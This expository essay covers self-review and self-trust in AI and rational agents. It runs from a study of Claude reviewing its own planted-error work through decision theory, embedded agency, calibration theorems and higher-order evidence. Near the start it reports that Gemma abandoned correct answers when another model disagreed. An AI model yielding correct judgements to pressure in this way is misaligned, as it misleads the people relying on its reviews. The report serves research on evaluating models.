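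Finding errors in longer work is harder. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each and had Claude review them under four conditions. The last column of the table shows F1, which combines the share of planted errors Claude found with the share of its complaints that were correct.

| Where the review took place | Planted errors found | False alarms per piece | F1 |
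|---|---|---|---|
| New session, with only the finished piece | 27.1% | 3.1 | 28.6 |
| Original session, one review | 28.3% | 4.2 | 27.1 |
| New session, with the original request as well | 21.8% | 3.2 | 23.8 |
| Original session, second review | 22.7% | 4.4 | 21.7 |

A review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the original one, though the language of the review also differed. It was only slightly better than a single review in the original session, and that difference was not statistically significant. Song had excluded one of the three runs of the single review because its records might not have been the model's unedited output. Including that run would have made the difference significant, so the result depends on a run that nobody can verify. The review in the new session produced fewer false alarms but did not find more errors.

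A new session removes the earlier conversation as well as the label. That conversation may contain misleading reasoning, but it may also explain unusual choices. The reviewer may also be easier to talk out of a correct answer. When another model disagreed, Gemma gave up its first answer 85% of the time if that answer was hidden from it, and 39% of the time if it could see that the answer was its own. A developer who hides authorship from a reviewing model should therefore wait for its judgement before telling it what other reviewers concluded.

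## Certainty about one's own choices in decision theory

A robot's position and a model's cut-off date are already fixed when the agent forms beliefs about them, but an agent's next action still depends on what it decides. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should assign any credence to an action while deciding whether to take it. Computer scientists have found that a program that is certain of its own action can choose badly.

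### Acts without probabilities

The standard theory of decision, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in the 1950s, separates acts, states of the world and consequences. The agent has a credence for each state $s$ and a utility for each consequence, and it values an act $a$ at

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s)\, U(a, s).$$

Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs a credence that it will rain, but she doesn't need a credence that she will carry the umbrella. Richard Jeffrey's later theory gave every proposition a probability, including propositions about the agent's own acts. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007), Isaac Levi considers this a mistake. He and Wolfgang Spohn hold that while an agent is choosing among options, it should have no credence about which one it will take.

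Spohn's simplest argument is that a decision maker picks the act he likes most, however probable it is, so its probability doesn't affect his choice. A second argument concerns bets. If someone is equally willing to buy or sell a $45 ticket that pays $100 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.45. This method fails for her own acts. Suppose a diner prefers white wine to red by an amount worth $4 to her. She will buy a $10 ticket that pays $15 if she orders red, because she can order red and come out $1 ahead. A $4 ticket that pays $6 has the same odds, but she declines it because the $2 gain is less than the $4 she would need to switch to red. Her decision depends on the size of the gain and not on the odds, so it doesn't show how likely she thinks she is to order red. Rabinowicz uses these figures in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002) to illustrate Spohn's point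 before criticizing it.

Levi's version goes further, and its premises are easier to examine one at a time:

1. An agent's credence in a proposition is the fair price of a bet on it, divided by the prize.
2. A diner who prefers red controls both her order and her bet. Suppose red is worth $10 to her and white $6, and a ticket that pays $5 if she orders red costs the full $5. Buying the ticket and ordering red is worth $10, the same as ordering red without it. She can therefore pay any price up to the prize, and her credence that she will order red is 1.
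3. An agent cannot choose an option that it is certain it will not take.
4. White is therefore not open to her. In general, only the best options are ever open, and the advice to choose the best never rules anything out.
5. Principles of rational choice must sometimes rule something out, so the agent should have no credences about its options.

Levi grants that an agent can have credences about its own choices without contradicting itself, but he thinks they would serve no purpose because the agent could not use them to value its options.

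The argument would also affect game theory, which often assumes that all players know that all players are rational. Each player then knows that he is rational, and so knows which moves he will not make. Rabinowicz points out that one-shot games usually require only that each player believe everyone else is rational. Such a player is sure about the others but not about himself, which reverses the usual asymmetry.

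### Three defences of self-prediction

Rabinowicz rejects the second premise. A motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate unless sure of changing lanes. Similarly, the diner may be willing to buy the ticket and order red, but she won't pay $5 for a ticket that can return at most $5 if she has any doubt that she would then order red. Levi answers that doing both is one of her options, so she must be certain that she will do both if she chooses to. If she has doubts, he argues, she is predicting and no longer deliberating. This saves the premise, but only by assuming that the agent is certain she will do what she decides to do.

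Rabinowicz accepts that an ordinary bet can't measure the diner's credence, because the offer changes what she will do. He concludes that betting is sometimes a bad measure of belief, and describes an unusual bet that would work. The diner agrees to trade a ticket that pays $100 if she orders red. The price is set in advance, and the other party decides afterwards whether she is the buyer or the seller. If she has no idea which she will be, the deal gives her no reason to choose one wine over the other. If her credence that she will order red is 0.7 and she judges the deal by its worse side, she will accept only a price of $70. At $60, she would lose $10 on average if she had to sell. But if she suspects which side she will be on, the deal affects her order again.

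Credences about one's own acts may also be useful. In the Death in Damascus puzzle, a man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death waits in whichever city it predicted he would visit. Suppose the prediction is right 90% of the time. If the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo is $p$, his credence that Death is in Aleppo is $0.1 + 0.8p$. When he leans towards either city, the other looks safer. Without a credence about his own choice, he could not notice that his leaning is evidence of where Death is. Rabinowicz adds a more ordinary use, which is to spend less time on options one is very unlikely to take.

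Joyce offers a second defence in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), and he also blames a flawed model of how to measure belief. Liu and Price describe his alternative in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019). As an agent weighs an act, her confidence that she will decide on it rises and falls with how good it looks, and she has decided when she becomes certain. Forming beliefs this way would be wishful thinking about most things, but beliefs about one's own decisions can make themselves true. Joyce agrees that "I will probably do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning. The remedy is to leave an act's probability out of the calculation of its value, which does not require denying that agents can assign probabilities to their own acts.

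Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) argues that Levi's view has implausible consequences. A diner who at noon has a credence of one half that she will order red wine would lose that credence when she opens the menu, although she has learned nothing that undermines it, and would regain it when she has decided. While deliberating, she could not even judge that she is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. Agents would also lack credences about some events that depend on their choices. If a man is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he could have no credence that she will worry. Hájek also imagines someone who uses her extensive knowledge of an unnamed agent to predict the agent's choice, then discovers that she is that agent. It would be odd if this self-locating discovery destroyed her prediction.

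### A special first-person standpoint

Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that such gaps are common. Miss Marple is 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. During that time it would be misleading to say that she is still 75% confident, but she has not reached a new figure. Liu and Price suggest that someone who is deciding is similarly between credences. They admit that the comparison is incomplete, since the diner has no new evidence to absorb.

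Their main argument comes from the philosopher Richard Moran. Someone who wants to know whether she believes it is raining normally looks at the weather, not at her own mind. Likewise, to know what she will do now, she considers what to do. Suppose a guest house owner asks a guest whether he will have toast, and then whether he expects to order toast today. The second question repeats the first, because he can answer it only by deciding. If she asks whether he expects to order toast tomorrow, she is asking for a forecast.

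A phone that tracked the guest's breakfasts could forecast today's order while he was still deciding. Liu and Price accept this, but they do not count the phone as part of the agent, because it has no responsibility for the decision. Their argument explains well why a forecast can't settle what to do, but it is less convincing as a reason why a person could not also make the forecast. Liu and Price consider much of the dispute verbal, since Joyce counts an intention as a kind of belief and Frank Ramsey, who pioneered the betting approach, did not. Both sides agree that someone free to choose may set aside evidence of what she is likely to choose. This agreement covers only the present decision, and many decisions depend on later ones.

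### Professor Procrastinate

In a case by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986), an editor invites Professor Procrastinate to review a book. Procrastinate is the best person for the job and has the time, but if he accepted, he would keep putting it off and never finish. If he declines, someone less expert will write an adequate review. Suppose the best review is worth 10, the adequate one 6 and no review 0. If his chance of finishing after accepting is $p$, accepting is worth $10p$ on average, so he should accept only if $p$ is above 0.6, and in the story $p$ is zero.

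Jackson and Pargetter conclude that Professor Procrastinate should decline to review the book, because if he accepted, he would never write the review. Their view, actualism, judges an act by what would in fact follow it. They also hold that he ought to perform the combined act of accepting and writing, even though he ought not to accept. Possibilists reply that he should accept, because accepting is the first step in the best course open to him. They object that only he would be stopping himself from writing, so actualism lets his own laziness excuse him from a duty.

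The ban on predicting one's own acts doesn't favour the possibilists, because Levi lets an agent predict his later choices just as he predicts other people's. The ban may extend to Procrastinate's overall credence that he will write the review, since that depends on whether he accepts, which he is still deciding. But he needs only the credence that he would write it if he accepted, which Levi permits.

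Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* gives a better reason not to treat one's later conduct as merely something to forecast. A philosopher who wants to run a marathon has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions. Another runner always keeps her resolutions but has only a 30% chance of getting a place in the race, by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. The first runner would be mistaken to see her own odds as the bookmaker does, because whether she trains is up to her, and thinking otherwise may cause her to fail. Vavova still thinks she should use her record when planning, much as a smoker who knows how hard it is to quit can arrange support first.

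This gives Procrastinate a reason to improve his odds rather than ignore them. If a co-author would raise his chance of finishing to 80%, accepting is worth 8 and he should accept. If nothing he can do today would improve his odds, the actualist answer is better. Accepting the review doesn't ensure that he will write it, and the editor would suffer if Procrastinate treated a later choice as already made.

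### Agents that reason about their own program

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has no credences about its own actions. It considers every program that might be generating its observations and gives a program of $n$ bits a weight of $2^{-n}$. It discards the programs that contradict what it has observed, uses the rest to calculate the weighted average reward from every possible course of action, and takes the first step of the best one. AIXI treats its actions as inputs to these programs, so it never has to predict them.

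None of these programs contains AIXI, so AIXI cannot consider that an opponent might have predicted its move by examining how AIXI works. *Embedded Agency* adds that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well don't cover a world that contains AIXI, because they assume that the true environment is among those AIXI considers.

An agent inside its world could try to include itself in its reasoning, but this leads to what *Embedded Agency* calls the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it knows its own program and the rules of its world. It searches for a proof that if it takes the $5 it gets some amount, and if it takes the $10 it gets less. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. No such proof should exist, but the statement "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0" causes a problem.

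1. Suppose the statement has a proof. The agent, if it searches long enough, finds the proof and takes the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of the statement is true.
3. It does not take the $10. In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half is true as well.
4. Therefore, if the statement has a proof, it is true. The agent can work this out from its own program.
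5. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system that can prove this much can prove the statement itself.
6. The agent finds that proof and takes the $5.

The proof is correct, and the statement "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0" is true, but only because the agent never takes the $10. The agent's mistake is to treat the statement as a description of what would happen if it did. Experience will not correct this mistake, because the agent expects $5 and gets $5 every time, much as the farmer who overrates her skill gets harvests that match her predictions.

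The same trouble arises with probabilities. The value of taking the $10 depends on the credence that the agent gets $10 given that it takes the $10 bill:

$$P(\text{gets 10} \mid \text{takes 10}) = \frac{P(\text{gets 10 and takes 10})}{P(\text{takes 10})}.$$

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, this is zero divided by zero, so it can't compare the two bills.

### Keeping an agent unsure of its act

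The simplest fix is to leave the agent with a little doubt, for example about whether its hardware will work. This makes the fraction well defined, but the answer can still be absurd. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always takes the left path and would take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent therefore associates the right path with being insane and the harm that would follow, so it keeps going left even if the right path is much better.

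Forced exploration works better. The agent occasionally takes each action at random, so it eventually picks up the $10 and learns what happens. If it chooses between the two bills at random 2% of the time, it keeps taking the $5 in 1% of its choices, losing an average of 5 cents per choice. Exploration is far more dangerous where a single wrong action can be fatal, as on the cliff's edge.

The agent also must not know when it is about to explore, or it may treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to ensure this is to have it take a different action whenever it is too sure which action it will take. Any confident prediction such an agent makes about its own action will then be wrong. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the related, more general claim that even full information about an agent that uses no randomness would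 not always be enough to predict a free choice.

An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from exploration, because a random act may have different consequences from the same act done predictably. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A rare random theft may be profitable, because the interviewer can't foresee it and might excuse it as a one-off. But if the agent concluded that stealing is profitable and made a habit of it, the interviewer would foresee this and not hire it.

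### Agents that predict themselves

Elliot Catt, Marcus Hutter and colleagues (2023) designed a version of AIXI that has credences about its own actions. Their agent, Self-AIXI, learns to predict its future actions from its past ones instead of searching through every possible plan. It estimates what each available action would lead to if it then behaved as predicted, takes the action with the best estimated result, and adds that action to the record it uses to predict itself. It thus treats its present action as chosen and its later ones as predicted, as an actualist would advise Professor Procrastinate to do.

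An agent that predicts it will always be lazy could get stuck, never starting anything that needs later effort. Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI's performance still approaches AIXI's. Each choice improves slightly on what the agent predicted of itself, and the next prediction takes the improvement into account. One assumption is that the agent's estimates stay sensible for actions it does not take, a condition the five-and-ten agent does not meet.

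In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), Alexander Meulemans and colleagues have the agent predict its actions and observations together, so that its actions can be evidence about the rest of the world. This matters most when the agent meets others like itself. Suppose two players each receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 5 and the cooperator 0. If an agent's credence that the other will make the same move is $q$, its expected payoff is $3q$ from cooperating and $5 - 4q$ from defecting, so it should cooperate when $q$ is above about 0.71. An agent that treats its own move as separate from the world defects, because defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other does.

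Meulemans and colleagues show that self-predicting agents can reach forms of cooperation that separate agents can't. They also prove that ideal agents of this kind can form consistent predictions of one another, although two programs that tried to do so by running each other would never finish. It is still disputed whether the cooperation is rational. A causal decision theorist would object that one player's move does not change the other's, so players should treat their own moves as evidence about the other player, not as a way to influence them. The proofs concern idealized agents, which no real computer could run exactly.

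### When certainty about one's own act is harmless

Certainty about oneself does no harm if it can't be false. Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, apply this to people who are unsure of their own minds. Jane's credence in rain is 0.5, but she thinks there is a 50% chance that her credence is something else. She can take a bet that pays her $2 if her credence is not 0.5 and costs her $1 if it is. She expects to gain 50 cents on average, but she is certain to lose because her credence is in fact 0.5. Isaacs and Levinstein propose a "self-confident" rule, which values each act as if the agent were certain of her actual credences, utilities and options. Under this rule, Jane should refuse the bet. But she is still unsure of her credences, so she may be unable to work out what the rule requires.

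An intention can make certainty about an act true. Once the diner decides on red, she is sure she will order it, and she is right because her decision leads her to order it. Liu and Price note that Joyce allows such certainty only about acts that the agent is deciding on now and that depend only on her decision. The marathon meets neither condition. Suppose complete confidence would raise the runner's chance of keeping up her training from 30% to 50%. This would help her, but she would still be overconfident by 50 percentage points.

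Like the diner, the agent that takes the $5 is certain of what it will do, and it is right. But while the diner compared the wines before becoming certain, the agent became certain before it had properly compared the two bills, and this certainty spoiled the comparison.

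## Why probability theory tells an agent to trust itself

An agent can assign credences to facts about its eyesight or its grip, as it can to facts about the weather, but it is harder for it to doubt the credences themselves. The standard theory of rational belief requires an agent to be coherent, which means that its credences obey the rules of probability and that it updates them on everything it learns. A coherent agent has to trust its own credences in several ways, whatever they are and however it got them.

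### A forecaster that cannot expect to be miscalibrated

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) proves that a coherent forecaster is certain of being well calibrated in the long run. Each evening the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, then sees whether it rains. It must derive every forecast from a single prior, which it fixes at the start and updates on everything it sees. The theorem assumes nothing else about the prior and nothing about the weather.

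Let $Y_i$ be 1 if it rains on day $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $\pi_i$ be the forecast from the evening before. A critic can test the forecaster on any set of days, such as those with a forecast near 30%, provided the critic picks each day before seeing its weather.

1. The forecast $\pi_i$ is the forecaster's average for $Y_i$, given all it knows. By its own lights, the error $Y_i - \pi_i$ therefore averages zero, whatever the earlier errors were.
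2. The errors are then uncorrelated, so their variances add up. Each variance is at most $\tfrac14$, so the sum of $n$ errors has a variance of at most $n/4$.
3. The average error has a variance of at most $1/(4n)$, which shrinks towards zero as the days accumulate.

It follows that the forecaster's credence in an average error of $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $1/(4n\varepsilon^2)$. For an error of 10 percentage points or more over 10,000 days, that is 0.25%. Dawid's full proof shows that if the test goes on forever, the forecaster has credence 1 that its average error will approach zero.

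This still leaves room for some self-doubt. The restaurant robot that is unsure of its grip delivers 95% of its trays if the grip is perfect and 76% if it is poor. If it has to forecast 1,000 deliveries in advance, it gives each one an 85.5% chance of success, knowing that this figure will prove too low or too high. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, find that a forecaster who gets no feedback expects to be calibrated only under certain conditions. A robot that sees each result before making the next forecast will learn which grip it has, and its forecasts will move to 95% or 76%. Even while it is unsure of its grip, it can't doubt that its forecasts will become calibrated.

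Even a terrible record doesn't change this. Suppose that each evening a forecaster names a temperature it considers the next day's high equally likely to exceed or fall short of. Over several years, the high exceeds that temperature on 80% of days. An onlooker would conclude that the forecaster guesses too low. But the forecaster took the whole record into account when it chose its latest figure, so it must still put the chance that the high will exceed that figure at one half. A forecaster with a more flexible prior would have raised its figures long before. A forecaster whose prior ruled out such a bias has to attribute the record to luck, and Dawid shows that it can't correct its figures to fit the record without becoming incoherent.

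Dawid found this disturbing, because it conflicts with "Cromwell's rule", the principle that nobody should give zero credence to a real possibility. Forecasters are often miscalibrated, so miscalibration is a real possibility. Dawid concludes that people should treat their own priors as they would a statistical program, and replace them if they perform badly. Doing so is incoherent, and Dawid admits that it isn't guaranteed to improve their forecasts.

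In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane finds the theorem's conclusion reasonable but doubts that anyone has the kind of prior the theorem assumes. It would have to specify in advance how the forecaster would respond to every future observation and scientific discovery. If Kadane is right, a person who recalibrates is usually correcting a rough approximation of a prior, and the theorem doesn't show that this is a mistake.

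### Weather that defeats every forecaster

Dawid left open whether some prior might be calibrated whatever happens. *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) proved that none is, and *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (Belot, 2013) gives a simpler version of the argument. Suppose it snows on exactly those days when the forecast probability of snow is below 50%. Then snow follows every forecast below 50% and no forecast of 50% or higher. At least one of these two kinds of forecast must keep recurring forever, and its average error never falls below 50 percentage points.

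A coherent forecaster gives such weather almost no chance. It gives each contrary day a probability of at most one half, so it gives 20 in a row a probability below one in a million. The argument applies to every forecasting method, coherent or not, but only the coherent forecaster is certain that this won't happen to it. Real weather doesn't respond to forecasts, but markets and opponents sometimes do.

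Belot also argues that such failures are the normal case, using a game in which two players take turns adding days to an endless weather record, as many as they like each time. One wants the forecaster to end up calibrated, and the other, the spoiler, tries to prevent it. At each turn the spoiler adds contrary days until the average error on low-forecast or high-forecast days exceeds 25 points. The other player can bring the errors back down, but the spoiler raises them again at the next turn, so they never settle at zero. Mathematicians call a set of sequences "meagre", or negligibly small, if a spoiler can always keep the record out of it. The records on which a forecaster is calibrated are therefore meagre, yet a coherent forecaster is certain of getting one. In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), whose title uses an old word for pride, Belot makes the same argument about other questions, such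 as whether a sequence is periodic, and concludes that the theory requires a kind of arrogance.

The charge depends on whether "meagre" is a good measure of what to expect. Zaffora Blando notes in *Pride and Probability* that the set of coin-toss sequences in which the share of heads settles at one half is also meagre. So by Belot's standard, someone tossing a fair coin forever should hesitate to expect half heads. That makes the standard a poor guide, though Belot is right that the forecaster's certainty comes from its own prior. Zaffora Blando agrees that nothing outside the prior guarantees success.

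Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, answers Belot by dropping the theorems' assumption of countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many exclusive possibilities add up to the probability that one of them is true. Without this rule, a coherent agent may give some credence to its own failure in the long run. But Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, show that for some hypotheses such an agent becomes ever more certain whatever the data. Sometimes it grows more certain of a falsehood, and it can't tell when this is happening. The agent admits that it might fail, but this doesn't affect its decisions.

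Others keep the assumption and ask how widely the charge applies. Zaffora Blando proves that for several fairly simple classes of question, an agent's beliefs converge to the truth on all but a meagre set of sequences, so its confidence passes Belot's test. Every sufficiently complex class still contains some questions on which the agent's confidence fails. In *Bayesian Convergence for Computably Bounded Agents*, Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025) consider agents whose credences a computer could calculate. They find that success is guaranteed on exactly the "algorithmically random" sequences, which are typical in a sense that programs can specify.

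### Why every credence rates itself best

A coherent agent also expects its present credences to be more accurate than any others it might adopt. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), Lewis calls a method of forming beliefs "immodest" if, by its own estimate, no rival method is more accurate. He compares choosing a method to reading consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines. A reader who trusts a magazine that recommends a competitor should switch to the competitor.

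Whether a credence is immodest depends on how one measures accuracy. The Brier score, which meteorologists use, charges a credence $q$ a penalty of $(1-q)^2$ if the statement is true and $q^2$ if it is false. Someone whose own credence is $p$ expects the penalty for $q$ to be

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p - 2pq + q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

The term $p(1-p)$ doesn't depend on $q$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q = p$. So whatever $p$ is, the agent expects to do best by keeping it. A scoring rule with this property is called "strictly proper". For the same reason, the agent that Hathidara trained to predict its own failures could not expect to score better by exaggerating, although $p$ in that case was the true chance of success rather than only the agent's opinion, as it is here.

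Suppose Anna's credence in rain is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.3, and that it rains on 40% of such days.

| | Penalty for Anna's 0.9 | Penalty for Ben's 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| What Anna expects | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| What Ben expects | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Actual average | 0.49 | 0.25 |

Anna and Ben each expect to beat the other by the same margin, but only Ben is right. Anna also expects a lower penalty for herself than Ben expects for himself, because her credence is more extreme and $p(1-p)$ shrinks as a credence $p$ approaches 0 or 1. An agent that is completely certain expects a perfect score.

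Philosophers count immodesty as a virtue because modesty undermines itself. A modest agent relies on its credences to estimate everything else, yet by those same credences it expects different credences to be more accurate. Joyce (2009), in *Accuracy and Coherence*, compares such an agent to someone who says "it is raining, but I don't believe it".

Joyce uses immodesty to choose between scoring rules. Suppose the penalty is the distance between credence and truth. Someone who knows that a die is fair has a credence of 5/6 that it won't land on six, and expects a penalty of 0.28. Being certain that it won't land on six would lower the expected penalty to 0.17. The same is true of the other five faces, so the person would minimize their expected penalty by being certain of each face that it won't come up, although one of them must. Joyce concludes that the rule is faulty, since 5/6 is plainly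 the rational credence. Immodesty is therefore partly a condition that philosophers impose on measures of accuracy.

Lewis says that immodesty is no reason to trust a method. A fortune-teller who asks her crystal ball whether crystal balls are reliable, and sees the answer "Yes", is immodest too. Lewis even found a case where requiring immodesty favours a bad method. In a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied, only one was immodest on any given evidence. After a single observation, it was the method that gives probability 1 to the next thing being of the same kind. Lewis took this as a reason to reconsider the choice of methods and the measure of accuracy.

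An immodest agent can still defer to others. Anna prefers 0.9 to every other number she could adopt now, but she expects a forecaster who has seen tomorrow's weather to have a penalty of zero. So she has good reason to ask that forecaster, if she trusts herself to understand the answer.

### When free information does harm

For an ideal agent, the value of free information is never negative, as the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Let $a^*$ be the act that looks best now. Then

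$$\mathbb{E}(U \mid a^*) = \sum_e P(e)\,\mathbb{E}(U \mid a^*, e) \;\le\; \sum_e P(e)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}(U \mid a, e).$$

The left side is the value of acting at once, and the right side is the value of looking at the evidence $e$ first. Whatever the evidence is, the best act given that evidence is at least as good as $a^*$, so the average over the possible evidence is at least as good too.

The right side assumes that looking does not itself lower the agent's utility or change anything else, and that the agent, after seeing $e$, will choose the act that is best by its present credences conditional on $e$. The proof therefore fails unless the agent is certain that it will update correctly.

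Suppose a hiker reaches a fork and is 80% sure that the left path leads to the hut. A sign names the correct path, but it is in a language she reads badly, and she sometimes confuses its words for "left" and "right". The table gives her chance of reaching the hut.

| How often she reads such signs correctly | Ignores the sign | Believes whatever she reads | Allows for misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
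| 100% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

If a hiker reads 70% of signs correctly and believes whatever she reads, looking at a sign lowers her chance of being right from 0.80 to 0.70. If she can foresee that she will believe what she reads, she does better not to look. A hiker who is certain that she reads signs correctly expects looking to raise her chance to 1.00, so she looks.

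The last column shows that misreading alone does no harm. A hiker who allows for her mistakes treats "I read it as right" as her evidence, instead of "the sign says right". Her credence in the left path then falls only to 0.63, so she still goes left, and the sign is useless but harmless. Good's theorem holds for her because she knows how unreliable she is and will remember it when she reads the sign, but it fails for an agent that expects to forget its own unreliability.

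### Trusting one's future self

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this trust into a general principle in 1984. The reflection principle holds that

$$P_0(q \mid P_1(q) = x) = x,$$

where $P_0$ is the agent's credence now and $P_1$ its credence later. If a man supposes that tomorrow he will be 70% sure of rain on Sunday, then on that supposition he should be 70% sure of it now. An agent that is certain it will learn only truths, forget nothing and update correctly will always satisfy the principle. Its present credence then equals the average of the credences it expects to have later. If it expects evidence to make it more confident on balance, it should be more confident already.

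David Christensen objected to the reflection principle in 1991 with the case of a drug that makes people confident they can fly. Someone who knows she is about to take it should not conclude that she will be able to fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the older example of Ulysses, who knew that the Sirens' song would entrance him and so had no reason to defer to what he would think while hearing it. The hiker who believes every sign violates the principle in the same way. Suppose she now imagines reading the sign as "right" and becoming certain that the left path is wrong. On that supposition, her present credence in the left path should be 0.63, but the principle requires zero.

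Van Fraassen defended the principle by showing that a bookmaker could guarantee that anyone who violates it loses money, by offering them some bets today and others tomorrow. Christensen replied that the same trick works on a couple. If a wife is 40% sure of rain and her husband is 60% sure, a bookmaker can buy from her, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and sell him an identical ticket for 60 cents. Together they lose 20 cents whether or not it rains, but neither is irrational for disagreeing with the other. The drug case suggests that a person may likewise have good reason to disagree with her later self.

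It is harder for a coherent agent to distrust its present self than its future self. With $P_0$ in place of $P_1$, the principle requires an agent's credence in $q$, given that this very credence is $x$, to be $x$. Any coherent agent that knows its own credences exactly will comply, because supposing something it is already certain of leaves its credences unchanged. So although such an agent can prepare for a drug it is about to take, it has no similar way to express the thought that it may already have taken one.

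### Coherent and wrong

Kadane's comment on Dawid describes a forecaster who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. This forecaster is coherent, expects a perfect Brier score and is certain of being calibrated. If an odd-numbered day is dry, the forecaster will have given that event a probability of zero, and probability theory does not specify how to update on such an event.

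Checking an agent's credences against one another wouldn't expose such a forecaster. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) studies these checks, which don't require knowing what actually happened. They can catch, for example, an agent whose probabilities for a statement and its negation don't sum to 1, but they can't detect an error in a coherent belief, however large.

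An agent earns trust in itself by comparing its forecasts with outcomes. Dawid cites evidence that experienced American weather forecasters are on the whole well calibrated, and that people in other studies are poorly calibrated. A coherent person in either group would be equally sure of being well calibrated in the long run, so this confidence can't show which group the person belongs to.

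## Whether an agent can coherently doubt its own reasoning

An agent whose credences all fit together may still learn that people who reason as it does are often wrong. In *Second Guessing* (2009), Roush describes a murder witness who is 95% sure that John did it, then learns that confident eyewitnesses tend to be overconfident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that this is especially so if they saw the crime under stress. Such findings are higher-order evidence, which concerns how reliable one's reasoning is rather than the question one is reasoning about (here, whether John did it). Fatigue, drugs and disagreement with an equally well-informed person can also supply it. The encyclopedia's *Higher-Order Evidence* entry gives the further example of discovering that one would have had different religious views if raised elsewhere.

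How much the witness should worry depends partly on how the police tested her memory. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that confident identifications are surprisingly accurate when the testing is done properly, but much less reliable when the lineup is unfair. Suppose the lineup was unfair, and that witnesses who were 95% sure after such lineups were right 70% of the time.

### Lowering the belief

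In *Higher-Order Evidence*, Christensen (2010) describes a woman who solves a simple puzzle: all bulls are fierce and Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, so Ferdinand is not a bull. She then learns that her coffee contained a drug. Four in five people are susceptible to it, and those who are feel normal but almost always get such puzzles wrong. Christensen argues that people in her position should become less confident in their answers, even if they made no mistake.

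If she may still rely on her solution, she can argue that her answer is plainly right, that the drug makes susceptible people answer wrongly, and that she must therefore be immune. But susceptible people are just as sure of their wrong answers and can argue the same way. Christensen concludes that she has to "bracket" her reasons, at least to some extent. If she sets them aside completely, her chance of being right is about 20%, the share of people who are immune.

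Elga defends a similar rule for disagreements, which gives the opinion of an equally good adviser the same weight as one's own. Two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads get $43 and $45. If each may use her own answer to decide who made the mistake, then after enough disagreements she could conclude that she is better at arithmetic, merely because she blamed her friend every time.

The drawback of bracketing is that the solver ends up doubting something her evidence proves, since the puzzle's premises entail the answer. A friend who knows all the same facts but drank no coffee can stay certain. By contrast, when a jury gets ordinary evidence, such as the news that the accused has an identical twin, every juror should become less sure, and none of them has to set any evidence aside.

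### Keeping the belief

In *Rationality's Fixed Point*, Titelbaum defends the opposite view, starting from the premise that it is never rational to hold a belief while believing that one ought not to hold it. Suppose rationality requires the solver to believe that Ferdinand is not a bull, but misleading evidence could make it rational for her to think that rationality forbids this belief. She would then have to keep a belief she considers irrational or drop one that rationality requires. Titelbaum concludes that no evidence can make it rational to be mistaken about what rationality requires. If so, the news about the drug can't make it rational for her to give up an answer she worked out correctly.

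According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio doubts that any general rule could tell people when to give up such beliefs. The rule would have to say how to respond rationally to evidence that one has responded irrationally, and fully general rules of this kind lead to paradoxes. Unlike Titelbaum, Lasonen-Aarnio thinks it can be rational to believe something while thinking that one's evidence does not support it.

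Sophie Horowitz objects that being sure of a conclusion that one's evidence doesn't seem to support has strange results. A pilot at 10,500 feet, for example, might calculate that she has enough fuel, then remember that thin air impairs judgement. If she stays sure about the fuel but grants that her evidence doesn't support this, she has to think she reached the truth by luck. If thin air made her ignore the warning, she should be glad, since clear thinking would have led her to a false belief. And if she did this often enough, she could count each belief as a success and conclude from her record that her judgement is excellent.

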